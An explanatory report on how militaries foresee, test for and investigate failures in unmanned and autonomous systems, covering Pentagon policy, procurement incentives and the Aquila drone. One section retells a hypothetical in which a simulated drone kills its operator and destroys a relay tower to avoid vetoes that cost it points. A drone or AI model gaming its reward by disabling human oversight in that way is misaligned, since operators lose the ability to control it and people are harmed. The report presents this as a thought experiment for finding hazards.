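# How armed forces foresee and uncover failures in unmanned and autonomous systems

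## What is a foreseeable failure, and who is supposed to find it?

An unmanned system is a vehicle or weapon with no person aboard, such as an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle. Either a distant operator or software steers it. An autonomous system is an unmanned system that chooses some of its own actions in the field without a person's continuous control. Armed forces now use unmanned systems in very large numbers. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon's group for autonomous warfare began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion.

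A foreseeable failure is one that available knowledge, analysis or earlier incidents gave good reason to expect. Many kinds of failure in unmanned and autonomous systems are easy to name in advance, such as radio links dropping, sensors misreading fog, and operators misunderstanding a button. Defence ministries employ several separate groups to look for such failures before troops depend on the equipment. Most of the public record of their work is American.

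### What changes without a crew

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines the official American terms. A remotely operated platform is one that an operator actively controls from another location. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected.

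These definitions depend on who picks the target, so they cover less than the word "autonomous" does in ordinary use. A boat that steers itself through traffic but fires only where an operator aims its gun is an autonomous system in the ordinary sense, but a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the same boat without its gun, even though several tonnes of boat at thirty knots can still kill people. Autonomy also does not require software that learns from data, since a boat can steer itself entirely by rules that programmers wrote.

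International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that the meaning is still disputed in Washington. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones, as well as the drone that strikes. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that the memorandum also directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive.

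Taking people off a boat removes a lot of safety work that nobody wrote down. Sailors hear a pump labouring, smell hot wiring or notice that the chart disagrees with a lighthouse they can see, and they pull back the throttle without consulting anybody. An operator ashore keeps some of that judgement but sees only what the cameras and radio link deliver. When software steers, somebody must have thought of the situation months earlier, written a response and checked that it works. That is why the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes safety responsibility as shifting from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

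Legal responsibility has not shifted in the same way. Directive 3000.09 still requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, even though they have lost much of their chance to prevent an accident. A commander can decline to launch a boat but cannot correct its code while it is at sea.

### Six ways for a patrol boat to fail

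The Department of Defense counts as a failure any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function. "Perceived" matters here, since an operator who wrongly believes that a boat has stopped responding may do something drastic about it. The directive's list of causes is long and unsorted. It runs from human error, malfunctions and coding errors to degraded communications, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Nearly everything on it fits into six classes:

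- mechanical or electrical failure
- lost communication
- software and integration failure
- failure of perception in unfamiliar conditions
- misunderstanding between people and machine
- enemy interference

An invented twelve-metre patrol boat that guards the approaches to a naval harbour can illustrate all six. It steers itself along a route and around other traffic. An operator ashore watches its cameras over a radio link and can take over the steering. Only the operator can fire its machine gun.

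Salt water can get into a connector on an uncrewed boat and cause the rudder to jam hard over. Crewed boats have mechanical and electrical failures too, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to steer with an emergency tiller.

On another patrol, the boat passes behind a headland and loses its link to the operator. CSIS treats reliance on a link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, since terrain, distance, electronic warfare or the curve of the Earth can cut it. Every link will drop sooner or later, so the boat's response needs to be examined. Its designers must choose in advance whether it stops, circles, carries on or goes home, and each choice is wrong in some places. A boat that stops may be sitting in a shipping lane, and one that heads straight home may cross a sandbank.

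Software and integration failures often arise where parts connect, so testing each part separately can miss them. Suppose the boat's compass unit reports headings from true north, while the autopilot, from a different supplier, expects magnetic north. Both passed their own tests, but the mismatch can put the boat several degrees off course. Because the difference between true and magnetic north varies from place to place, the error may be negligible where the factory tested the boat and serious where the navy uses it.

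A wooden fishing boat crosses ahead of an unmanned vessel at dawn, in mist and low sun. The vessel's recognition software was trained on pictures of steel ships in clear daylight, and it classifies the boat's low shape as a wave. No part has broken and the code runs as its programmers intended, so a fault log may not record the error.

The operator ashore sees the fishing boat and presses "pause", expecting the unmanned boat to stop. The button only suspends the patrol plan, so the unmanned boat holds its last speed and heading. Directive 3000.09 requires controls that make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, but a label that seems clear to the engineer who wrote it can still mislead a tired sailor.

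An enemy chooses when to interfere. It might transmit false satellite-navigation signals, slightly stronger than the real ones, and draw the boat a few metres at a time into hostile waters. Often the enemy deliberately causes one of the other five kinds of failure. Jamming, for example, causes a lost link, and a decoy causes a failure of perception. Failure rates from peacetime trials are therefore a poor guide to wartime rates.

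Different classes of failure also combine. Neither the recognition error nor the misread button would have endangered the fishing boat alone. A fault in one vessel can also cause a collision with another. In a test off California in July 2025, one US Navy unmanned boat stalled and another struck it.

### Known, knowable and unpredictable

A failure is foreseeable if somebody knew of it beforehand or could have discovered it. If the patrol boat sinks the fishing boat, an inquiry may find that a technician had replaced the same corroded connector on two earlier boats and written it in a maintenance log. It may also find failures that nobody knew of but that ordinary work would have revealed. An afternoon with both suppliers' documents would have exposed the compass mismatch, and the harbourmaster could have told anyone who asked that wooden boats go out at dawn. Other failures are unforeseeable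 because no evidence of them existed beforehand, such as one caused by an enemy's first use of a jammer built on a principle that nobody on the boat's side had seen.

The boundary is harder to draw when a technician has logged a problem that the programme manager doesn't know about, because an inquiry then has to decide whose knowledge counts. It is also possible to predict a kind of failure without predicting its details. Nobody could have described that jammer in advance, but the directive lists jamming, along with unanticipated situations in general. A designer can make the boat slow down whenever its position sources disagree, whatever the cause. Even if an inquiry accepts that the jammer was a surprise, it should still ask why the boat kept going at full speed when two position readings were a mile apart.

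A foreseeable failure is not always someone's fault, either. A list of hazards for the patrol boat might run to several hundred entries, and the programme might have money to fix thirty. Leaving an unlikely hazard unfixed can be a sound decision even if it later causes a failure.

Knowing the outcome makes such decisions hard to judge fairly. In three experiments reported in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who learned how an event had ended came to see that ending as relatively inevitable. He called this tendency "creeping determinism". In a study closer to an accident inquiry, Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) asked people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood that might damage a riverside property. One group weighed the evidence before any flood, as if at an administrative hearing, while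 others weighed parallel evidence after a flood, as if at a trial.

Temple Law's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24 per cent of those judging beforehand wanted the precaution, while 56.9 per cent of those judging afterwards thought the city should have taken it. The second figure includes a group given special instructions to counter the bias. A decision that most people accepted beforehand therefore seemed negligent to most people afterwards. Those who knew of the flood also rated its prior probability higher. Some of the gap may come from the difference between a hearing and a trial, and a board of engineers might do better than these participants did.

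Research on hindsight bias has produced mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's findings. One succeeded in 2021, with 890 participants and a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two lower-profile attempts, in 2024 and 2025, failed. The wider literature is much more favourable. *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a paper on training in health care, cites a review that counted more than 800 articles on hindsight bias and describes the effect as robust across ages, cultures and professions. It adds that safety experts have often blamed the bias for accident reports that teach less than they could. The effect is probably real, but none of these figures gives its size among military investigators.

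An inquiry can guard against hindsight by relying on dated evidence from before the event, such as a hazard list, a test report or an earlier accident. It should also count equally strong warnings that were not followed by a failure. A memo about a connector looks less damning when it is one of four hundred memos about different parts.

### From requirement to service

A new system begins as a written requirement, then moves through a contract, a design, a series of tests and finally fielding, when the armed forces issue it to the units that will use it. At each stage, a different body has the best chance of catching a particular kind of fault.

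| Stage | Who should look | What they should catch on the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and contract | The programme office, which manages the purchase | A demand to "avoid all traffic" that no tester could ever check |
| Design | Safety engineers, through hazard analysis, a structured search on paper for ways the design could cause harm | A rudder that can jam with no fallback, and a lost-link response that parks the boat in a shipping lane |
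| Developmental test | Developmental testers, who check the system against its specification | The mismatch between compass and autopilot |
| Operational test | Operational testers, who put ordinary military users in realistic conditions | Sailors who take "pause" to mean "stop" |
| Before and after fielding | A red team, a group that plays the adversary | False navigation signals that lead the boat astray |
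| Service | Accident investigators | The cause of a collision, and the same fault in sister boats |
| Any stage | Auditors, chiefly the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | A programme that skipped one of these steps or ignored its results |

The fishing boat at dawn does not fit neatly into this table. Developmental testers would find the fault only if the specification included wooden hulls and mist, and operational testers would find it only if such a boat happened to cross the range or had been hired for the test.

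Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to carry out developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever route the services use to buy them. This includes the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding that has fewer formal steps than a major programme. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the developmental tests. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) sets standards for the operational tests and judges the results for the systems under its oversight. After fielding a weapon, the services must also monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests.

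Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, unless the weapons belong to an exempt group, such as supervised defences against incoming attacks on a ship or base. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often this process has stopped or changed a weapon, because DefenseScoop reports that the department has disclosed little about which weapons it has covered.

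The first row of the table is changing. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, who will report directly to the top of the department. One manager could apply lessons from one boat to the next more easily than separate offices could, but may also feel pressure to deliver on every programme at once.

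Testers tend to join programmes late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which bring testers in early, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major and middle-tier programmes, which receive most of the money for weapons, largely did not. GAO called the testers' present role reactive and made 13 recommendations, all still open in March 2026.

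The Navy rejected one proposal outright, which would have required testers to include a process for continuing user feedback in their plans. It offered instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to join their test planning teams. On the patrol boat, the requirement would mean that a sailor must try the "pause" button while engineers can still change it cheaply. Under the Navy's alternative, a sailor may be invited to help plan the tests, but doesn't have to be. The Pentagon agreed to require testers' advice in acquisition strategies, where a programme first decides how it will buy and test, and plans to finish rewriting those policies by January 2028.

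## How do military leaders and policymakers talk about the limits of these systems?

American officials seldom claim that unmanned and autonomous systems never fail, but they disagree about how much failure to accept and when. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI, and the strategy he issued that month treats early failure as a way to learn. Directive 3000.09 reflects an older position that a weapon must work in realistic tests before troops rely on it. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI models should not run fully autonomous weapons until they become more reliable.

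### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, dated January 9, 2026, comes from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. In it, Hegseth tells senior leaders that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The strategy doesn't define the word or estimate the size of either risk.

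The strategy covers every kind of AI. One of its seven leading projects pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, and another gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. The sentence about imperfect alignment sets the same tolerance for a chatbot that wastes a clerk's morning by garbling a travel form as for a patrol boat that could kill a fishing crew by mistaking their boat for a wave.

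Hegseth's wording on testing is ambiguous. He orders leaders to eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes data sharing, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". He might mean that they should clear the queues that delay tests. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing rules among the obstacles. His January 12 speech, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists as part of the same campaign, doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Air University reports that he named test and evaluation among the areas where barriers now count as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

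The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board may be able to waive its testing rules, although the strategy does not mention the directive. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, sets up the board. His office also oversees developmental testing, so he is responsible for both the tests and the removal of whatever slows a programme down. Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, report that Michael believes the department has historically used too little AI and must now adopt it rapidly.

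The case for fielding systems quickly is serious. Opponents change their jammers and decoys, so a boat that spends three extra years in trials may arrive with defences against the wrong threat. Sailors also keep doing the dangerous work during those years. The strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. GAO found a similar use of early and repeated user feedback at leading companies.

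Hegseth expects the seven projects to work by "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". This is plausible for a cheap prototype on an empty range, where engineers can watch it fail without anyone getting hurt, but much less so for a rare fault in a system already guarding a harbour. The strategy requires measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on the mission, plus a benchmark for the "objectivity" of AI models, but not a count of errors or near misses. A frequent fault would probably show up as poor mission results, but one that appears once in a thousand patrols would not.

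### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The strategy also required officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days, so that suppliers could not forbid particular military uses. Anthropic's terms already forbade two such uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the department was using its model, Claude, for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning.

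Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026 and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the new clause. Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", by which he meant roughly what the directive calls autonomous weapon systems. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

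The statement doesn't include failure rates, test results or a threshold at which a model would become reliable enough. It still deserves some weight, because suppliers rarely tell a large customer that their product can't do a job. But Anthropic also benefits financially from a reputation for caution.

The Pentagon's public replies were mostly about who should decide how the military uses Claude. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military personally. Neither remark addresses whether the models are reliable. If Parnell meant what he wrote, the two sides disagreed less about what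 Claude should do in 2026 than about who could change that later. The department's concern was reasonable, since no commander wants a supplier to decide mid-war which missions its software will support. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful and found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech about AI safety. On September 25 a federal appeals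 court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate a product. She saw its history as a response to hostile states, not to a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear its Pentagon case, and the request was still pending on November 20 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win would come late for Anthropic's military business. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90 per cent of its classified AI work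 had already moved to other suppliers and that the rest should follow within the month.

The appeal concerns the limits of procurement law, so a ruling would not settle whether such a model can safely run a weapon. Constantin reports that the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without prior government approval. This protects commanders from having a supplier switch off their software, but it could also delay a supplier's fix for a dangerous fault.

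### The drone that turned on its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated drone assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator could veto a strike. Vetoes kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the vetoes.

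News outlets around the world reported the simulation as real. An Air Force spokeswoman denied that the service had run one, and in early June the society added a correction. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

He had a point. Engineers look for hazards by imagining failures that have not happened. They can work out, for example, that a patrol boat programmed to stop when it loses its control link could end up stationary in a shipping lane. Software trained to maximise a score also sometimes does so in ways its designers did not intend. But if the software in the story earned nothing for a strike without permission, killing the operator would gain it no points. The story is therefore useful as a hypothetical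 that prompts developers to check how a real training programme awards points.

Hamilton's audience, however, heard a test result. A simulation that produced this behaviour would have been evidence about actual software, while a thought experiment is only a reason to investigate. After the Air Force denied the test, readers knew that it had not taken place but still did not know whether any real system had a scoring rule with the same flaw. There is no good evidence that the week of embarrassing headlines led other officers to say less about failures in public, though it may have. A speaker can prevent this confusion by saying at the start that a failure is imagined, naming the design choice that would cause it, and saying whether anyone has checked.

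### What officers tell researchers

Officers face less pressure when they answer an anonymous survey than when they speak in public. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports his October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train potential generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army uses in a large war against an equal opponent, then rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. A computer randomly varied nine features of each description, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and the rules governing its use. This lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes trust by itself.

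Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Trust in fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, compared with 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human. Combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust further. Trust rose with precision, from 0.59 at the lowest level offered to 0.70 at the highest. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 in the descriptions with the most deaths. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Another would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is" but accepted that it was a big part of the future.

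Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism, but even full autonomy scored above the midpoint on average, which suggests a milder view. The officers seem willing to trust an autonomous system under certain conditions, which are close to what a tester would measure.

The sample is small and unusual. In an earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko reported nearly 100 good responses and said that the sample did not represent the armed forces, or even the Army and Navy. It is also not entirely clear what the officers were rating, because the scenario mentions only a new technology in a large war. They could have pictured anything from a drone to planning software. The earlier account presents the results as evidence about trust on the battlefield, while the 2026 article applies them to strategic decisions. The officers answered long before the current generation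 of AI models, and without the fatigue or fear of a real crisis.

In November 2023 Lushenko put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American students to become officers. The cadets, who were younger, trusted the technology more than the war college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed a lot to the mission. If the difference lasts, future commanders may press testers less about error rates. It could equally disappear as the cadets gain experience, since one survey cannot separate the effect of age from that of years of service.

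Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer's approval to field a system is therefore weak evidence that the officer expects it to work.

Competition with other countries seems to affect officers and the public differently. A Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 found that 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing them. In Lushenko's survey, whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to officers' trust. The two questions differ, because a person can support building a weapon without trusting it. Still,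 the officers' answer is more useful for judging reliability, because a rival's purchase is a reason to hurry but not evidence that the American version works.

### Do leaders stress capability over complexity?

In 2026, Hegseth and Michael, at the top of the Pentagon, talk about speed and adoption. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum on drones had a similar emphasis. Leaders also talked this way before the current administration. In 2024, Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote that soldiers "could sip coffee in their offices" while AI managed robotic war machines. Lushenko quotes that line as an example of leaders assuming trust that his respondents did not give automatically.

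Counterexamples exist, but fewer come from people in command. Hamilton's job was testing, and he chose to tell a large audience about a failure. Robert Ashley, a retired lieutenant general who once ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in 2024 that trust "remains essential". Britain's Ministry of Defence wrote the same year that human control must be considered across a system's whole life. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued in June, emphasizes speed but also calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. Directive 3000.09 sets out the demand for proof before use most fully, but no serving senior commander seems to have publicly championed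 that demand.

This section relies on a handful of quotations, and reporters prefer bold ones. A speech that launches a programme is also unlikely to list its faults. The January strategy is a partial test of whether internal papers are franker, since Hegseth addressed it to senior leaders and commanders. It is no more cautious than the speech he gave three days later, though it does say that alignment may be imperfect. But the department chose to release it, and papers about faults in particular weapons are more likely to stay secret, so officials may well know more about those faults than the public record shows.

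How openly a document discusses failure seems to depend more on the writer's job than on whether the document is public. The directive and the Pentagon's guidebook on testing autonomous systems are both public and discuss failure openly. Specialists wrote them for people who build and test weapons. Those readers also have to follow the January strategy, which says that future funding will depend mainly on how much people use an AI system and what it does for the mission. The strategy also refers exercises that make no meaningful use of AI to the Pentagon's cost office for possible budget changes. A programme manager who reports a complicated fault gains no users by doing so, and may lose some while engineers fix it.

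## Why does procurement favour capability over complexity?

Managers of military programmes have to secure funding years before anyone knows how hard the system will be to build. They can say in one sentence what it will do, but engineers need much longer to find out how many parts and connections must work and how many situations the system must handle. A manager who lists these difficulties early gives rivals an argument for taking the money. By the time the difficulties appear, the officials who promised the capability have often changed jobs.

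### How a promise wins a budget

Suppose two Navy offices want money for a harbour patrol boat. One promises a boat that avoids all traffic. The other promises only that its boat will avoid steel ships in clear daylight, and asks for two more years to find out whether it can avoid wooden boats in mist. The first request is more attractive, even though both offices may know equally little about mist.

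Francis (2013), a senior GAO auditor, told Congress in the testimony *Defense Acquisitions* that a new product costs a private firm money until customers buy it. For a military service, a new programme can work more like revenue, because it may justify a bigger budget.

Francis gave the example of a programme due for a decision in August 2016. Its funding had to be in the budget that went to Congress in February 2015, 18 months earlier, when the requirements, technology and cost estimates might all still be uncertain. Once a programme has won its money in a hard budget fight, officials find it very difficult to take the money back.

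Companies face a similar temptation. A supplier that includes the cost of solving the mist problem in its bid can lose to one that ignores it, and the buyer can't easily tell whether a low bid reflects better engineering or wishful thinking. Francis noted that the winner of a contract gains considerable power, and that the customer becomes less likely to walk away as the product nears production. An optimistic bidder can therefore hope to recover the omitted cost later.

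By then the contract contains the requirement to avoid all traffic. Sullivan (2014), another GAO director, told senators in *Defense Acquisitions* that separate organisations set requirements, allocate money and manage purchases, so nobody in particular is accountable for accepting an unrealistic requirement. The programme manager inherits a plan that may be "fatally flawed" and usually has to carry it out.

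A realistic test threatens a manager in this position. Francis listed delayed testing and optimistic assumptions among the practices that help a programme avoid interruption, and the middle tier of acquisition gives some programmes another way to put tests off. A demonstration is much safer for the manager because the engineers choose the day, the weather and the route, and can repeat the run until it works. A video of the patrol boat weaving between two steel launches at noon may be honest, but a buyer can't learn from it how the boat would handle fishing boats at dawn.

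Managers also tend to stay in their posts only briefly, so one manager gets the credit for the contract and the first demonstration, and a successor has to find the money for repairs.

The same pressures continue after a system is fielded. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the US Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army still continued the project for more than a decade. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes that his own squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. He blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders no good way to object. This is one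 participant's account, but he also reports that the Army was still publishing papers praising the pairing months after announcing that it would end the programme.

Francis concluded that cost growth and delay persist because they "enable more programs to survive". This is an experienced auditor's judgement, not a measured effect. Weapons also run late because they are difficult to build or an enemy changes tactics. Programmes can also resist the incentives. Sullivan reported that 50 of the Pentagon's 80 major programmes had reduced their total costs over the previous year. But the combined cost of all 80 had still grown by $448 billion since their first full estimates, and the average delay was 28 months.

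### Fifty parts and 190 links

Reliability falls faster than most people expect as a system grows. Suppose that the patrol boat needs fifty parts to work, and that each part works on 99 per cent of patrols. If the parts fail independently, the chance that all of them work is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

The supplier can truthfully describe every part as 99 per cent reliable even though the boat will fail on about four patrols in ten. For the whole boat to be 99 per cent reliable, each part would have to be about 99.98 per cent reliable, failing on only one patrol in roughly 5,000.

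Independence means that the failure of one part does not change the chance that the others fail. Real parts share compartments, power supplies and software, so they often fail together. This makes a boat that needs all fifty parts more reliable, because the failures fall on the same few patrols instead of spreading over many. If all fifty always failed together, the boat would work 99 per cent of the time.

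A shared cause of failure is most harmful when it affects both a system and its backup. If two steering computers each fail on one patrol in a hundred, and their failures are independent, both should fail on only one patrol in 10,000. If both run the same faulty software, they may fail together on one patrol in a hundred, because the second computer gives no protection against that fault.

The calculation also leaves out failures caused by interactions between parts, such as the mismatch between the patrol boat's compass and its autopilot. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* components, so doubling the components from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs that may need checking from 45 to 190. Engineers leave many pairs unconnected, but heat, vibration and radio noise can link parts that are not wired together. Some faults occur only when three parts interact, and 20 components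 have 1,140 possible groups of three.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident when several small failures combine. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another so quickly that nobody has time or slack to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He also warned that extra safety devices can add new interactions.

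Taking the crew off a boat tends to tighten the coupling, because nobody aboard can slow down and gain a few minutes to think.

Perrow has had critics. Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run complex and tightly coupled operations with very few disasters. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior people stop an operation. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow had not defined complexity and tight coupling precisely enough to measure them, and that the theory fits only a small share of major accidents. Many other major accidents follow warnings that managers ignored.

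The critics are probably right that a dangerous system can have a good safety record for a long time. But an aircraft carrier's record depends on thousands of trained people who practise together every day, and a new unmanned programme has nothing comparable. For someone buying a patrol boat, Perrow's most useful point is that each extra function brings interactions nobody has listed yet, so adding it costs more than buying the part.

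### Aquila, 1979 to 1987

The US Army began developing Aquila in 1979 as a small propeller-driven drone that four soldiers could carry. It was supposed to show commanders what lay beyond the next hill. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Rodrigues, 1997), GAO testimony on two decades of drone purchases, describes how the Army then added requirements. Aquila had to fly by autopilot, find targets by day and night, mark them with a laser for guided artillery shells and survive Soviet air defences. To survive, it needed a radio link that resisted jamming, but that link degraded the video, which made targets harder to find.

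GAO's *Results Of Forthcoming Critical Tests Are Needed* (1984) gave an early warning that the Army was expanding the drone's role on the battlefield before flight tests of the whole system had confirmed that its technical problems were solved. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1986) reported that by then the Army itself questioned the value of the contractor's tests and expected to run out of aircraft before finishing the operational test.

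That test took place at Fort Hood, Texas, between November 1986 and March 1987, and the Army recorded 105 flights. GAO's *Aquila Remotely Piloted Vehicle* (1987) compared the results with the Army's own criteria:

| Step in the mission | Army's criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch within 60 minutes | 80% | 34% |
| Complete the flight after launch | 70% | 84% |
| Find stationary groups of armoured vehicles | 30% | 12.3% |
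| Correct ordinary artillery fire on stationary targets | 85% | 39% |

Aquila met every mission requirement on 7 of the 105 flights, or just under 7 per cent. Some of the individual figures are open to argument. Army testers counted 53 launches as timely, instead of 36, after excluding delays caused by a previous mission. They also thought the artillery criterion was too strict. With a looser one, the success rate on that measure would have been 78 per cent.

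The criteria themselves were a bigger problem, because nobody had worked out whether a drone that met all of them would be useful. Together, the first two required success on only 56 per cent of missions (0.80 × 0.70). GAO calculated that a drone could meet the full set while succeeding on 24 per cent of missions or less. The tests also took place in daylight and good weather, and the mission results did not account for enemy air defences.

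Aquila's reliability scores multiply in the same way. The aircraft and its equipment avoided serious technical failure in 81 per cent of launches, 92 per cent of flights and 93 per cent of recoveries. Each rate is fairly high, but multiplied together they give an overall reliability of 69 per cent. When the Army included mistakes by the soldiers operating the drone, reliability fell to 49 per cent.

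Even these scores may be generous. The scorers left out several significant failures because these happened before the order to start a mission, and in doubtful cases the scorers tended to blame soldiers instead of the machine. Contractor staff joined the scoring discussions, and GAO found that the Army's scorers accepted their arguments with little debate. The Pentagon denied that the contractor had undue influence and said most of the trouble came from troops who did not know how to use the system. Better training would have helped, and test officials thought more methodical searches would have found more targets. But the soldiers at Fort Hood were typical of those who would have used Aquila in a war, and GAO concluded that the system was too complex for them.

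A demonstration can protect a programme, as the Army's next step shows. It planned another test with smaller search areas, no camouflaged targets and the drone attached to a manned aeroplane. GAO pointed out that these conditions could raise the detection rate without any improvement in Aquila. Attaching the drone to an aeroplane also made it impossible to test the launcher, which had caused many of the failures. The Army intended to demonstrate most of its other fixes only after deciding whether to start production.

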